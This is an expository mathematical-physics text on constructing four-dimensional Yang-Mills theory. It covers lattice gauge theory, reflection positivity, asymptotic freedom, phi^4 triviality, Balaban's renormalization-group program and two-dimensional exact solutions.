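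$$U_p=U_{12}\,U_{23}\,U_{34}\,U_{41},\qquad S=\frac{2}{g^2}\sum_p \mathrm{Re}\,\mathrm{tr}\,(1-U_p).$$

Each term is zero if $U_p=1$ and positive otherwise. In *STATS 369*, notes on a Stanford course by the probabilist Sourav Chatterjee, Lin (2025) proves that the sum becomes the Yang-Mills action for a smooth field. Around a small square, the terms of order $a$ in the exponents cancel in pairs. The terms of order $a^2$ are the commutator and the differences in $A$ between opposite sides. Together they make up the curvature, so $U_p\approx e^{a^2F_{\mu\nu}}$. The trace of $F_{\mu\nu}$ has no real part, so the first surviving term in $\mathrm{Re}\,\mathrm{tr}\,(1-U_p)$ is $-\tfrac12 a^4\,\mathrm{tr}\,F_{\mu\nu}^2$, which agrees with the earlier formula for a tiny loop.

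The factor $a^4$ turns the sum over plaquettes into an integral over spacetime, and the result is the action $S(A)$ given earlier. In $n$ dimensions the integral would absorb $a^n$, leaving a factor $a^{4-n}$ that $g$ would have to compensate for. In four dimensions this factor is 1, so on this argument $g$ could stay the same at every spacing.

That conclusion is wrong because typical fields are not smooth. For small $g$, the lattice field can be treated as approximately Gaussian. If we write $U_p=e^X$, each component of the matrix $X$ has a mean square of about $g^2/2$, whatever the spacing. The curvature is $X/a^2$, which grows without limit as $a\to0$, but the derivation assumed it stays fixed. Lin compares the problem to the passage from a random walk to Brownian motion, where a standard argument leads from smooth paths to typical ones. That argument requires Gaussian fluctuations, so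 it does not apply here.

### Finite integrals without gauge fixing

To average over all fields, one needs a notion of volume on $G$. A compact group has exactly one that assigns total volume 1 to the group and does not change when one multiplies every element by a fixed matrix. This is Haar measure. For the phases of electromagnetism, it is the uniform distribution of an angle. SU(2) has the shape of a three-dimensional sphere, and its Haar measure is the uniform distribution on that sphere. The lattice average of a quantity $O$ is

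$$\langle O\rangle=\frac1Z\int O(U)\,e^{-S(U)}\prod_{\text{links}}dU ,$$

with an independent Haar measure on each link.

In a finite box everything here is finite. There are finitely many links, each ranges over a space of volume 1, and every plaquette term lies between 0 and $2N$, where $N$ is the size of the matrices. With $P$ plaquettes,

$$e^{-4NP/g^2}\le Z\le 1 ,$$

so one never divides by zero or infinity. The integrals can still be enormous. Davies, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Lattice Quantum Chromodynamics*, a review for the Particle Data Group, give $64^3\times128$ sites as a typical size for current simulations. For SU(3), with four links per site and eight real parameters per link, that makes an integral over about a billion variables.

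Gauge symmetry leaves these integrals finite. For example, the weight of a single plaquette depends only on the product $V=U_1U_2U_3U_4$. Changing variables from $U_1$ to $V$, with the other three links held fixed, preserves Haar measure. The integrals over those three links then each give a factor of 1. In the continuum the corresponding redundant integrals are infinite, so physicists have to fix a gauge there.

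Restricting attention to gauge-invariant quantities also loses nothing. Lin averages an arbitrary function of the links over random gauge transformations, which gives a gauge-invariant function with the same mean. For a single SU($N$) link matrix, this average is zero.

Gauge fixing is still possible on the lattice and can be convenient. If a set of links contains no closed loop, setting them all to the identity leaves every gauge-invariant average unchanged. In two dimensions this reduces the theory to independent Markov chains, which is why so much is known about that case. Perturbation theory, the expansion in powers of $g$, requires a choice of gauge even on the lattice.

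These definitions are short enough to write in Lean. Douglas, a member of the committee, did so with Fred Rajasekaran in *lgt*, a 2026 library that also contains a proof of exponential decay of correlations at very strong coupling.

### Why reflection positivity survives

Konrad Osterwalder and Erhard Seiler proved reflection positivity for lattice gauge theory in *Gauge field theories on a lattice* (1978) by fixing the gauge on some of the links. Jaffe and Janssens proved it without gauge fixing in *Reflection Positive Doubles* (2016), and their proof also covers quantities that are not gauge invariant.

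The reflection plane lies halfway between two layers of sites, so it cuts some links at their midpoints. Each half of a cut link becomes a separate link with its own independent Haar measure. The product of two independent Haar-distributed matrices is also Haar distributed, so splitting the links this way doesn't change any averages.

Now take a plaquette that straddles the plane and so contains two cut links, with midpoints $m$ and $m'$. Let $M$ be the product of the matrices from $m$ to $m'$ along the positive-time side, and $\tilde M$ the product along the mirror-image path. To go round the plaquette, one travels out by $M$ and back by $\tilde M^{-1}$. The matrices are unitary, so

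$$\mathrm{tr}\,U_p=\mathrm{tr}\,(M\tilde M^{-1})=\sum_{a,b}\overline{\tilde M_{ab}}\,M_{ab}=\sum_{a,b}(\Theta M_{ab})\,M_{ab} .$$

As before, $\Theta$ reflects in time and takes the complex conjugate. Each term is a quantity at positive times multiplied by its image under $\Theta$. The conjugate trace has the same form.

The weight $e^{-S}$ contains the exponential of these traces with the positive coefficient $1/g^2$. The power series of the exponential also has positive coefficients, and products keep the form, because $(\Theta A)A\,(\Theta B)B=\Theta(AB)\,AB$. Up to a positive constant, the straddling plaquettes therefore contribute a factor $\sum_k(\Theta G_k)G_k$, where each $G_k$ lives at positive times. All other plaquettes lie entirely on one side and contribute $e^{-S_+}$ or its mirror image. The integral over the two sides then splits into a product, and for any $F$ at positive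 times

$$\langle(\Theta F)F\rangle=\frac{\text{const}}{Z}\sum_k\left|\int F\,G_k\,e^{-S_+}\,dU_+\right|^2\ge0 .$$

Wilson's lattice theories are reflection positive at every coupling and every lattice spacing, so any continuum limit of them is also reflection positive, without further proof. Jaffe and Janssens call the lattice result a miracle, since Wilson chose the action for its gauge symmetry and its behavior on smooth fields, not for reflection positivity.

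The proof depends on the particular action. Davies and colleagues describe "improved" actions, which add loops of six links to reduce errors in simulations. The simplest of these gives the larger loops a negative coefficient, so the argument above no longer applies and the action can lack a property that a construction needs.

### What the lattice breaks

A lattice has preferred directions. It is unchanged only by shifts of whole cells and by 192 of the infinitely many rotations in four dimensions, so Euclidean invariance, the axiom that becomes special relativity in real time, fails at every non-zero spacing.

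A free field shows how large the failure is. In the continuum a wave of momentum $p$ enters the action through $p^2$. On the lattice the corresponding expression is

$$\sum_\mu\frac{4}{a^2}\sin^2\!\Big(\frac{ap_\mu}{2}\Big)=p^2-\frac{a^2}{12}\sum_\mu p_\mu^4+\cdots .$$

The correction depends on direction. The sum $\sum_\mu p_\mu^4$ equals $p^4$ along an axis and $p^4/4$ along the main diagonal, so the corrections in these two directions differ by a fraction $a^2p^2/16$ of $p^2$. This difference is about 6 per cent at $ap=1$, and each halving of the spacing at fixed $p$ divides it by four.

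In Yang-Mills theory, too, Davies and colleagues put the leading errors at order $a^2$. The only gauge-invariant local term without extra powers of $a$ that respects the lattice's symmetries, including reflections, is $\sum_{\mu<\nu}\mathrm{tr}\,F_{\mu\nu}^2$, which is also invariant under all rotations. Without gauge symmetry, fluctuations could generate a term like $\sum_\mu\mathrm{tr}\,A_\mu^4$, which singles out the axes and does not shrink with $a$. This is a good reason to expect rotational symmetry to return in the limit, but the argument counts powers of $a$ as if the fields were smooth. A proof has to show that the full correlation functions become rotationally invariant.

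### What counts as a continuum limit

A lattice simulation gives correlations as functions of the number of cells, and the user chooses the physical length $a$ of each cell. If correlations between distant plaquettes fall off as $e^{-n/\xi}$ over $n$ cells, the physical correlation length is $\xi a$. For this length to stay fixed as $a\to0$, $\xi$ must go to infinity. Physicists therefore look for a critical value of the coupling $g$ at which $\xi$ diverges. For gauge groups such as SU(2) and SU(3) in four dimensions, they expect this value to be $g=0$ (Chatterjee, 2018, *Yang-Mills for probabilists*).

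This definition uses a finite $\xi$, which amounts to assuming a mass gap. To construct the theory without proving a gap, one needs another yardstick. One natural choice uses Wilson loops. Write $W(R,T)$ for a rectangular loop with sides $R$ and $T$, fix a physical length $L$, and consider the ratio

$$\frac{\langle W(L,L)\rangle\,\langle W(2L,2L)\rangle}{\langle W(L,2L)\rangle^2} .$$

For each spacing, one tunes $g$ so that this ratio keeps a chosen value. A continuum limit exists if all the other gauge-invariant averages, suitably rescaled, then converge as $a\to0$. The limit is trivial or wrong if they converge to the averages of a free or constant field.

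The ratio is useful because single loops do not converge by themselves. A long rectangle describes a very heavy quark and antiquark that sit a distance $R$ apart for a time $T$, and their energy is

$$V(R)=-\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\log\langle W(R,T)\rangle .$$

It includes the energy of each charge's own field, which grows without limit as the spacing shrinks. In Chatterjee's formulation of the problem, the logarithm should behave like

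$$\log\langle W(R,T)\rangle\approx-c\,(R+T)-d\,RT ,$$

with $c\to\infty$ as $a\to0$ and $d$ fixed. Only the part left after one subtracts the first term would have a continuum limit. Chatterjee was unsure in 2018 whether the subtraction is needed at all. In the ratio above the perimeters cancel, because the loops on top and below have the same total length. A positive $d$ would mean that pulling the quarks apart costs energy in proportion to the distance, which is confinement, and existence does not require it.

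The box must also grow to infinite size. Because the group is compact, averages at a fixed spacing converge along some sequence of growing boxes. Different sequences might give different limits, and Chatterjee notes that above two dimensions it is not known in general whether the limit is unique when $g$ is small.

### How the coupling must change

To find the right $g$ for each spacing, average out the shortest distances and see what remains. Split the field on a lattice of spacing $a$ into a slowly varying background and fluctuations with wavelengths between roughly $a$ and $2a$. If $g$ is small, the fluctuations are nearly Gaussian, and one can integrate over them. The result depends on the background through a new action, whose leading term is again the integral of $\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$ with a different coefficient. For SU($N$),

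$$\frac{1}{g^2(2a)}=\frac{1}{g^2(a)}-\frac{N}{8\pi^2}\Big(4-\frac13\Big)\ln2 .$$

The $-\tfrac13$ comes from the gluons' charge. Charged fluctuations screen other charges, as electrons and positrons do in electromagnetism, which weakens the force at larger distances. The 4 comes from the gluons' spin, which makes them act like small magnets that line up with the background field and strengthen it. The spin effect is twelve times as large, so the coupling becomes weaker at shorter distances. This is asymptotic freedom, which Gross and Frank Wilczek, and independently David Politzer, discovered in 1973.

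Set $b=11N/(48\pi^2)$, so that one doubling lowers $1/g^2$ by $2b\ln2$. Repeating the step from $a$ up to a fixed length $L$ gives

$$\frac{1}{g^2(a)}=\frac{1}{g^2(L)}+2b\ln\frac{L}{a} .$$

We want the physics at the length $L$ to stay the same, so $g(L)$ is fixed and the formula determines $g(a)$. One can remove the arbitrary $L$ by defining a quantity $\Lambda$, with the dimensions of an inverse length, through $1/g^2(L)=2b\ln\big(1/(L\Lambda)\big)$. Then

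$$\frac{1}{g^2(a)}=2b\ln\frac{1}{a\Lambda} .$$

For SU(3), $b=11/(16\pi^2)\approx0.0697$, and each halving of the spacing raises $1/g^2$ by $2b\ln2\approx0.097$. Starting from $g^2=1$:

| Halvings of the spacing | $1/g^2$ | $g^2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.97 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 2.93 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 10.66 | 0.09 |

Reducing $g^2$ from 1 to 0.5 takes $1/0.0966\approx10.4$ halvings of the lattice spacing, which make it about 1,300 times smaller. Davies and colleagues put the spacings of present simulations between about 0.1 and 0.04 femtometres, with the finest near 0.03. Going from 0.1 to 0.03 femtometres takes less than two halvings.

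The formula above is the one-loop result, the first term of an expansion in $g^2$. The next term only changes the count from 10.4 halvings to just under 10, but its total contribution to $1/g^2$ grows without bound as the halvings continue. In the $n$th halving below $L$, $g^2$ is roughly $1/(2bn\ln2)$. The one-loop term adds the same amount to $1/g^2$ in each halving, so its total is proportional to $n$. The next term adds an amount proportional to $g^2$, which is roughly proportional to $1/n$, so its total grows like $\ln n$. The terms after that are proportional to $g^4$ and shrink like $1/n^2$, so their sum is finite.

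Tuning $g$ by the one-loop formula alone makes the physical scale grow as $(\ln(1/a))^{51/121}$. The tuning must therefore include the second term exactly, while the later terms only change the value of $\Lambda$.

### The scale Λ

The classical theory contains no length. In four dimensions $g$ is a pure number, and if one stretches a solution of the classical equations, the result is another solution. The quantum theory has $\Lambda$. Solving the one-loop formula for it gives

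$$\Lambda=\frac1a\,e^{-1/(2bg^2)} .$$

The quantities $a$ and $g$ on the right side both go to zero while $\Lambda$ stays fixed. Changing $g$ at fixed $a$ only changes $\Lambda$, which is the same as changing units. Different values of $g$ therefore give the same Yang-Mills theory, and pure SU(3) theory has no adjustable number. If the theory has a lightest particle, that particle's mass is a fixed multiple of $\Lambda$, and so is the mass of every other particle. Another choice of lattice action multiplies $\Lambda$ by a known constant and should not change the ratios between the masses.

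No power series in $g$ can produce such a mass. Let $x=g^2$ and $f(x)=e^{-1/(2bx)}$. With $y=1/x$, the ratio $f(x)/x^n$ equals $y^ne^{-y/2b}$. This goes to zero for every $n$ as $x$ falls to zero, because the exponential shrinks faster than any power of $y$ grows. So $f$ and all its derivatives vanish at $x=0$. Every term of its Taylor series there is zero, and perturbation theory in $g$ gives zero at every order, even though $f$ is positive for $x>0$. For SU(3) at $g^2=0.1$, $f$ is about $7\times10^{-32}$.

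The small number matters because it multiplies $1/a$, which is large enough to offset it. A calculation to the hundredth order in $g$ that finds no mass gives no evidence about whether there is one.

### The scalar theory that becomes free

A simpler theory shows what can go wrong. Take a field $\varphi$ with one real value at each site and the action

$$S=\sum_x a^4\Big[\tfrac12(\nabla\varphi)^2+\tfrac12m^2\varphi^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{4!}\varphi^4\Big] ,$$

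where $\nabla$ is the lattice difference. With $\lambda=0$ this is a free field, and $\lambda>0$ makes its particles scatter. There is no gauge symmetry and no spin, and at one loop the coupling changes in the opposite direction:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda(L)}=\frac{1}{\lambda(a)}+\frac{3}{16\pi^2}\ln\frac La .$$

Because $1/\lambda(a)$ is positive, $\lambda(L)$ must be smaller than $16\pi^2/\big(3\ln(L/a)\big)$, however strong the interaction is on the lattice. This bound goes to zero as the spacing $a$ does, but slowly. Even when $L$ is $10^{100}$ times the spacing, $\lambda(L)$ can be as large as 0.23. In the limit, $\lambda(L)$ is zero and the particles do not interact.

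This calculation uses the one-loop formula at large $\lambda(a)$, where it is unreliable, so for decades the result was only a strong hint. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved it in *Marginal triviality of the scaling limits of critical 4D Ising and $\phi_4^4$ models* (2019). They showed that every scaling limit of these lattice models near their critical point is Gaussian, so the correlations of four fields reduce to products of correlations of two. Their proof also covers the Ising model, the infinite-$\lambda$ limit in which each site has the value $+1$ or $-1$.

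Aizenman and Jürg Fröhlich had independently proved the same for five or more dimensions in 1981 and 1982. According to *The work of Hugo Duminil-Copin* (2022), four dimensions needed a "singular correction" to the earlier bounds. Roughly, those bounds relate the strength of the interaction to the chance that two random paths meet. Above four dimensions, distant paths usually miss each other. In four, the chance that they meet falls only logarithmically, and the earlier estimates were too imprecise to show this decrease.

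Perturbation theory does not show this. One can calculate scattering in $\varphi^4$ theory to any order in $\lambda(L)$, remove the cutoff order by order, and get finite, non-zero answers. Yet the lattice theories that were supposed to justify those answers converge to a free field, the trivial outcome that the Clay problem rules out.

### From asymptotic freedom to a proof

Yang-Mills theory avoids this problem. As the lattice spacing shrinks, the coupling at that spacing goes to zero, while the coupling at a fixed distance $L$ can stay non-zero. The infinities come from the shortest distances, where the fluctuations are closest to Gaussian and the calculation is most accurate. Each halving of the spacing adds a step with a smaller error than the last, and the errors beyond second order have a finite sum. In $\varphi^4$ theory, an interacting limit would need a strong coupling at the short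 distances where the calculation has to be controlled. Most physicists therefore regarded the existence of Yang-Mills theory as very likely, though Chatterjee mentions doubts even about the logarithmic growth of $1/g^2$.

The argument assumes what a proof would have to establish. The formula for $g(2a)$ comes from an expansion that treats the fluctuations as small everywhere. They are small at a typical place, but the lattice has a great many places. In the Gaussian approximation, the chance that a given plaquette has $\mathrm{Re}\,\mathrm{tr}\,(1-U_p)$ near 1, far outside the range of the expansion, is roughly $e^{-4/g^2}$. For SU(3) a region of physical size $1/\Lambda$ contains

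$$\frac{1}{(a\Lambda)^4}=e^{2/(bg^2)}\approx e^{29/g^2}$$

cells. The cells win easily. As $g\to0$, large fluctuations become rarer per cell and yet more numerous in any fixed volume. Somebody has to show that they do not spoil the averages, and no finite number of terms in the expansion can do this.

Besides the coupling, the action after each averaging step contains infinitely many other terms, such as larger loops and products of loops, and a proof has to bound all of them through an unlimited number of steps. These bounds control only the action, so the proof must still control the correlation functions that appear in the axioms.

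The argument does not help at large distances. As $L$ approaches $1/\Lambda$, $1/g^2(L)$ goes to zero in the one-loop formula and the coupling diverges, but the expansion becomes unreliable well before that point. Working in a box much smaller than $1/\Lambda$ avoids this problem, because the coupling there is weak at every distance. But the Clay problem requires a theory on all of $\mathbb{R}^4$, and asymptotic freedom does not show how to enlarge the box.

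## Earlier attempts to control the continuum limit

Constructive field theory, the branch of mathematical physics that builds quantum fields with complete proofs, began in two and three dimensions, where refining the lattice weakens the interaction much faster than in four. In $d$ dimensions, the interaction strength at lattice spacing $a$ depends on $g^2a^{4-d}$. Halving the spacing ten times divides this quantity by about a million in two dimensions and by 1,024 in three. In four dimensions the factor $a^{4-d}$ equals 1, so the interaction weakens only through the slow logarithmic running of $g$.

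### Scalar fields and fermions

In two-dimensional $\varphi^4$ theory, the mean square $c$ of the free field grows only as $(\ln\Lambda)/2\pi$, where $\Lambda$ is the cutoff. Replacing $\varphi^4$ with $\varphi^4-6c\varphi^2+3c^2$ removes the infinities. This expression has a minimum of $-6c^2$, at $\varphi^2=3c$. As $\Lambda$ grows, the minimum goes to minus infinity, and some fields get an enormous weight $e^{-S}$.

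In 1966 Edward Nelson showed that fields with a very negative interaction do not make the total weight infinite in a finite volume. With waves only up to wavenumber $\Lambda$, the interaction cannot fall below about $-(\ln\Lambda)^2$, up to a constant. It can go lower only if shorter waves contribute an unusually large amount, which has a probability of at most about $e^{-\Lambda^\delta}$ for some $\delta>0$. This probability shrinks much faster than the weight $e^{C(\ln\Lambda)^2}$ grows, so the total stays finite. Most later work also depends on showing that such fields are rare enough.

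Three dimensions are harder, because the mass then needs two separate infinite corrections. James Glimm and Jaffe proved the main upper bound, and Joel Feldman and Osterwalder extended the results to infinite volume at weak coupling. Dimock (2011), in *The Renormalization Group According to Balaban*, states the bound in a two-sided form:

$$e^{-C\,\mathrm{Vol}}\;\le\;\frac{Z}{Z_0}\;\le\;e^{\,C\,\mathrm{Vol}} .$$

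$Z$ is the total weight of all fields, $Z_0$ is the same quantity for the free field, and Vol is the volume of the box. The constant $C$ is the same for every lattice spacing and every box. Tadeusz Balaban, John Imbrie and Jaffe use the term ultraviolet stability for the bounds needed to control a continuum limit, and this bound is the simplest of them.

A theory can be constructed even if its coupling runs logarithmically. In the mid-1980s, two groups constructed the two-dimensional Gross-Neveu model, an asymptotically free theory of interacting fermions. The exclusion principle limits how many fermions can occupy a small region, so with a cutoff in place, the expansion in the coupling converges. Gauge fields are bosons, and their expansion diverges, so large fields need a separate treatment.

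### Averaging a gauge field over blocks

Balaban developed such a treatment in a long series of papers in *Communications in Mathematical Physics*, which reached Yang-Mills theory in three dimensions by 1985 and in four by 1989. Dimock remarks that other researchers were slow to adopt the method because each application took many papers. He explains the method using $\varphi^4$ theory in three dimensions, where the steps are easier to see.

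Divide the lattice into cubes with $L$ sites on a side, and let $(Q\phi)(y)$ be the average of the field $\phi$ over the cube with centre $y$. If $\rho_0(\phi)$ is the original weight, the weight of a coarser field $\Phi$, with one value per cube, is

$$\rho_1(\Phi)=\text{const}\int \exp\Big(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_y\big(\Phi(y)-(Q\phi)(y)\big)^2\Big)\,\rho_0(\phi)\,d\phi .$$

As $\alpha \to \infty$, $\Phi$ becomes exactly the block average. A moderate $\alpha$ allows small deviations, which makes the calculations easier. The integral over $\Phi$ does not depend on $\phi$, so the right prefactor keeps the total weight $Z$ unchanged. One then shrinks the coarse lattice to the original spacing and repeats. In the original units, $N$ steps take the lattice spacing from $L^{-N}$ to 1, so controlling very short distances means controlling a very large number of steps.

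A gauge field needs a different average. The mean of group elements usually lies outside the group: 1 and $-1$ both belong to SU(2), but their mean is 0. Links at different places also change differently under gauge transformations. To define the coarse link between neighbouring centres $y$ and $y'$, Balaban uses many paths. For each site $x$ in the cube around $y$, the path $\Gamma_x$ goes from $y$ to $x$, then straight across to the corresponding site in the next cube, and from there to $y'$. Let $U(\Gamma_x)$ be the product of the link matrices along this path, and $\Gamma_0$ the direct path. In essence, the average is

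$$V(y,y')=\exp\Big(L^{-d}\sum_x\log\big[U(\Gamma_x)\,U(\Gamma_0)^{-1}\big]\Big)\,U(\Gamma_0) .$$

Because all these paths have the same endpoints, a gauge transformation changes each bracket to $h(y)[\cdots]h(y)^{-1}$, and the logarithm, the sum and the exponential preserve this form. So $V(y,y')$ becomes $h(y)\,V(y,y')\,h(y')^{-1}$, as a link should, and the coarse theory is again a lattice gauge theory with exact gauge symmetry. But the logarithm of a matrix is unambiguous only near the identity, so the formula works well where the curvature is small, and a different method is needed elsewhere.

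### The background field and the running coupling

Many fine fields have the same block averages $V$. Balaban's next step is to expand around the one with the smallest Wilson action, called the background field. *The Variational Problem and Background Fields in Renormalization Group Method* (Balaban, 1985) proved that this field exists if every coarse plaquette is close enough to the identity. Among fields with small curvature, it is unique up to gauge transformations. The proof is by induction on the number of averaging steps. It starts from the background field for one step fewer, which almost has the right averages, and improves it with corrections that shrink by a fixed factor each time. The required closeness to the identity depends only on $L$ and the dimension, so the condition does not become stricter as the number of steps grows.

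We write each fine link as $e^XU_V$, where $U_V$ is the background field and $X$ is the fluctuation around it. Because $U_V$ minimizes the action, its expansion has no terms linear in $X$ for fluctuations that keep the averages fixed. The quadratic terms make $X$ approximately Gaussian, and the higher terms carry extra powers of $g$. We still have to choose a gauge for $X$, but this loses no generality because the action is gauge invariant.

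Why not integrate over the whole field at once? Electromagnetism shows the difficulty. The correlations of its massless field fall only as a power of the distance, so distant parts of the lattice always influence each other. A fluctuation whose average vanishes in every block cannot have a long wavelength. In one dimension, for example, a function $f$ with average zero on an interval of length $\ell$ satisfies

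$$\int (f')^2\,dx\;\ge\;\frac{\pi^2}{\ell^2}\int f^2\,dx .$$

Every fluctuation therefore adds at least a minimum amount to the action, as if it had a mass of about $1/\ell$, and correlations between fluctuations fall off exponentially beyond a few blocks. Integrating over $X$ then gives an action for $V$ that is a sum of local terms, and the terms that involve large regions are exponentially small. The long waves stay in $V$ until later steps.

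Most of these local terms shrink by at least a factor of $L^2$ when one rescales the lattice. Gauge symmetry forbids a mass term, which leaves a constant and the Yang-Mills action itself. The constant cancels in all averages. The other term changes the coupling:

$$\frac{1}{g_{k+1}^2}=\frac{1}{g_k^2}-\beta_k ,$$

where $\beta_k$ is close to $2b\ln L$, as the one-loop formula of the previous section predicts. Balaban constructed the exact $\beta_k$ for small fields, together with all the other terms in the action. This turns asymptotic freedom from a statement about a series in $g$ into a recursion with bounded errors, as long as no field is large.

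### Regions where the field is large

Large fields occur in almost every configuration if the lattice is fine enough. After each averaging step, Balaban therefore divides the lattice into small-field and large-field regions and sums over all possible divisions. He uses the expansion in the small-field regions, where it works, and only a crude upper bound on the weight in the large-field regions.

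The threshold has to satisfy two opposing requirements. Take a plaquette to be large if it differs from the identity by more than $g\,p$, with $p=(\ln 1/g^2)^r$ for some fixed power $r$. As $g\to0$ the threshold goes to zero, so the small fields really are small. But a plaquette above it has an action of at least about $(gp)^2/g^2=p^2$, and hence a weight of at most

$$e^{-\text{const}\,\cdot\,(\ln 1/g^2)^{2r}} .$$

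If $r>1/2$, this is smaller than any power of $g$.

The previous section found that even much larger fluctuations, with probability $e^{-4/g^2}$ per plaquette, are numerous in a region of $e^{29/g^2}$ cells. A toy calculation shows why such numbers need not be fatal. Suppose that each of $n$ independent blocks contributes a factor 1 if its field is small and a tiny factor $\delta$ if it is large. Summing over all possibilities gives

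$$(1+\delta)^n=e^{\,n\ln(1+\delta)}\approx e^{\,n\delta} .$$

Each block adds only $\delta$ to the exponent, even if the total $n\delta$ is huge. Most of $\delta$ is a constant that cancels in averages. But $\delta$ also depends slightly on the surrounding field, and this dependence changes the coupling and the other local terms by small amounts.

Real blocks are not independent, and a large-field region lasts for many steps. Because the bounds on it are crude, each further step may multiply its contribution by some constant, which could amount to a factor $C^N$ over all $N$ steps. In three dimensions the coupling on the finest lattice is proportional to $L^{-N}$, so $\ln(1/g^2)$ is proportional to $N$ and the initial weight is $e^{-\text{const}\cdot N^{2r}}$. This more than compensates for $C^N$. In four dimensions $1/g^2$ is only proportional to $N$, so the initial weight is $e^{-\text{const}\cdot(\ln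 N)^{2r}}$. This is smaller than any power of $1/N$, but for large $N$ it cannot compensate for $C^N$.

A review of *Large field renormalization. I* (1989) describes Balaban's solution. At each stage, he sorts the connected pieces of the large-field region. He leaves alone those whose weight is still small enough to offset the effect of a given number of further steps. He absorbs the others into the exponent, as in the toy calculation, and corrects the action for their effect. By then, blocking has made an old region small compared with the current lattice cells, so its influence resembles that of any other local term. This procedure, which Balaban calls the $\mathbb{R}$ operation, keeps the expansion convergent through an unlimited number of steps.

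### What Balaban proved in four dimensions

The final theorem is in *Large field renormalization. II* (1989). It concerns pure lattice gauge theory on a four-dimensional torus, a box whose opposite sides are joined, and assumes that all the effective couplings $g_k$ lie between zero and some small number $\gamma$. Under this assumption, the weight keeps its form after every step, and the partition function, after dividing out known constants, satisfies upper and lower bounds like those for $\varphi^4$, uniformly in the lattice spacing.

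A small enough starting coupling meets the condition, provided that the $\beta_k$ have a common upper bound. But couplings that go to zero at a fixed distance also meet it, and they would give a free theory. An interacting limit therefore also requires tuning the starting coupling as in the previous section.

Bounds on $Z$ also do not determine correlation functions, and a sequence that stays between two positive numbers need not converge. It always has a convergent subsequence, and Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor (1992), in *Construction of YM4 with an infrared cutoff*, expected this to give limits for "smoothed Wilson loops", though different subsequences might have different limits. Smoothing is essential because the average of an ordinary Wilson loop tends to zero, driven by the energy of the field of the charge that the loop represents. Convergent subsequences exist for ordinary loops too,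 since the average never exceeds the size of the matrices, but their limit is zero.

Bringmann, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation*, point to another gap. Balaban's procedure ends with a theory of block averages of block averages, and a Wilson loop built from those is not a Wilson loop of the original field. Nobody has worked out how the two loops are related, even in two dimensions, where the continuum theory is known. To find a correlation function, one would have to include the observables in the integral from the start and follow them through every step. Christopher King did this in 1986 for a U(1) gauge field with a Higgs field in two and three dimensions, and showed that the correlation functions converge and satisfy some of the Osterwalder-Schrader axioms.

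Specialists describe Balaban's four-dimensional work differently. In 1992 Magnen and colleagues called it the only completed rigorous program on the problem, but found its consistency very hard to check because the results were scattered over so many papers. Bringmann and colleagues write only that Balaban "made progress" toward ultraviolet stability in four dimensions, and the lecture notes *Renormalization group according to Balaban-Dimock* (2025) mark the four-dimensional case as incomplete. In the Clay description, Jaffe and Witten saw ample indication that known methods could be extended to give Yang-Mills theory on a four-dimensional torus. The disagreement matters because a gap in one of Balaban's papers would carry over to any result built on it. A Lean proof removes this risk, since it has to contain every lemma it uses.

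### A construction in a fixed gauge

Jacques Magnen, Vincent Rivasseau and Roland Sénéor tried to construct the correlation functions of the gauge field $A$ itself, for SU(2) in a finite box. These depend on the gauge, and the authors chose the axial gauge, $A_0=0$, where 0 is the time direction. The curvature then has no commutator in its time components, $F_{0m}=\partial_0A_m$, and the action becomes

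$$S=\tfrac12\int(\partial_0A)^2+\tfrac12\int F_{\text{space}}^2 .$$

Both terms are non-negative. The first is quadratic and gives a bell curve, and the second can only reduce that weight. In the more common Feynman gauge, the interaction can be negative on its own, which makes large fields harder to exclude.

In the axial gauge, the first term is zero for a field that does not change in time. The propagator in momentum space is $1/p_0^2$, which is infinite at $p_0=0$, so perturbation theory breaks down. Magnen and colleagues therefore use the axial gauge to bound the large fields and change to a gauge like Feynman's where the field is small. *Rigorous results on the ultraviolet limit of non-Abelian gauge theories*, by Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor, also discusses the Gribov ambiguity, in which a condition on the derivatives of $A$ selects several copies of the same physical field. Using the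 second gauge only for small fields helps with this problem, because the copies appear only when the field is large.

The construction cuts off waves with high momentum instead of using a lattice. This breaks gauge invariance, so terms must be added to the action to restore it. One of them is proportional to $A^4$ and could have had the wrong sign, which would favour large fields. The construction avoids this by using a cutoff that stays at 1/2 over a long range of momenta, rather than falling smoothly from 1 to 0. The $A^4$ term then suppresses large fields.

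This term keeps the field below about $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the coupling. On a lattice the compactness of the group has the same effect. Perturbation theory needs a tighter bound, because at $A\approx1/\lambda$ the interaction $\lambda^2A^4$ is of order $1/\lambda^2$. The positivity of the axial gauge improves the bound to about $\lambda^{-1/2}$, at which $\lambda^2A^4$ is of order 1. The improved bound holds only with high probability, so one again has to separate out rare large-field regions. The gauge in the small-field regions depends on the large, slowly varying fields around them, which produces an extra determinant in the integral. Much of the paper shows that the bounds still hold with this determinant included.

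The main theorem states that the resulting correlation functions satisfy the Slavnov identities, which express invariance under small gauge transformations. This is important evidence that the limit is a gauge theory, since the cutoff had broken the symmetry. But the paper outlines the convergence proofs without giving every detail. It constructs no gauge-invariant fields such as $\mathrm{tr}\,F^2$, and leaves out instantons, which are topologically non-trivial fields. It also doesn't prove reflection positivity, though it suggests that starting from a much finer lattice could give it. The construction is limited to a finite box because the coupling becomes strong at large distances, where there was no solvable model to expand around.

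In the 1980s, Paul Federbush pursued a third approach, which divides a continuum field into cells of different sizes and wavelengths. It had produced stability results but no finished construction when Magnen and colleagues wrote their paper.

### Exact solutions in two dimensions

In two dimensions pure Yang-Mills theory needs none of this. Let $p_t(U)$ be the probability density of a random walk on the gauge group that starts at the identity and takes very many tiny steps during a time $t$. Give each plaquette of area $s$ the weight $p_{g^2s}(U_p)$, which for small areas is close to Wilson's. Two neighbouring plaquettes share one link $W$, and integrating over it gives

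$$\int p_s(XW)\,p_t(W^{-1}Y)\,dW=p_{s+t}(XY) ,$$

because a random walk for a time $s$ followed by one for a time $t$ is a random walk for a time $s+t$. The merged plaquette has a weight of exactly the same form, with the areas added. Refining the lattice therefore changes nothing, and the continuum limit of the Wilson loops is immediate. On an infinite plane, a simple loop around an area $R$ has the average $Ne^{-\kappa g^2R}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant that depends on the group.

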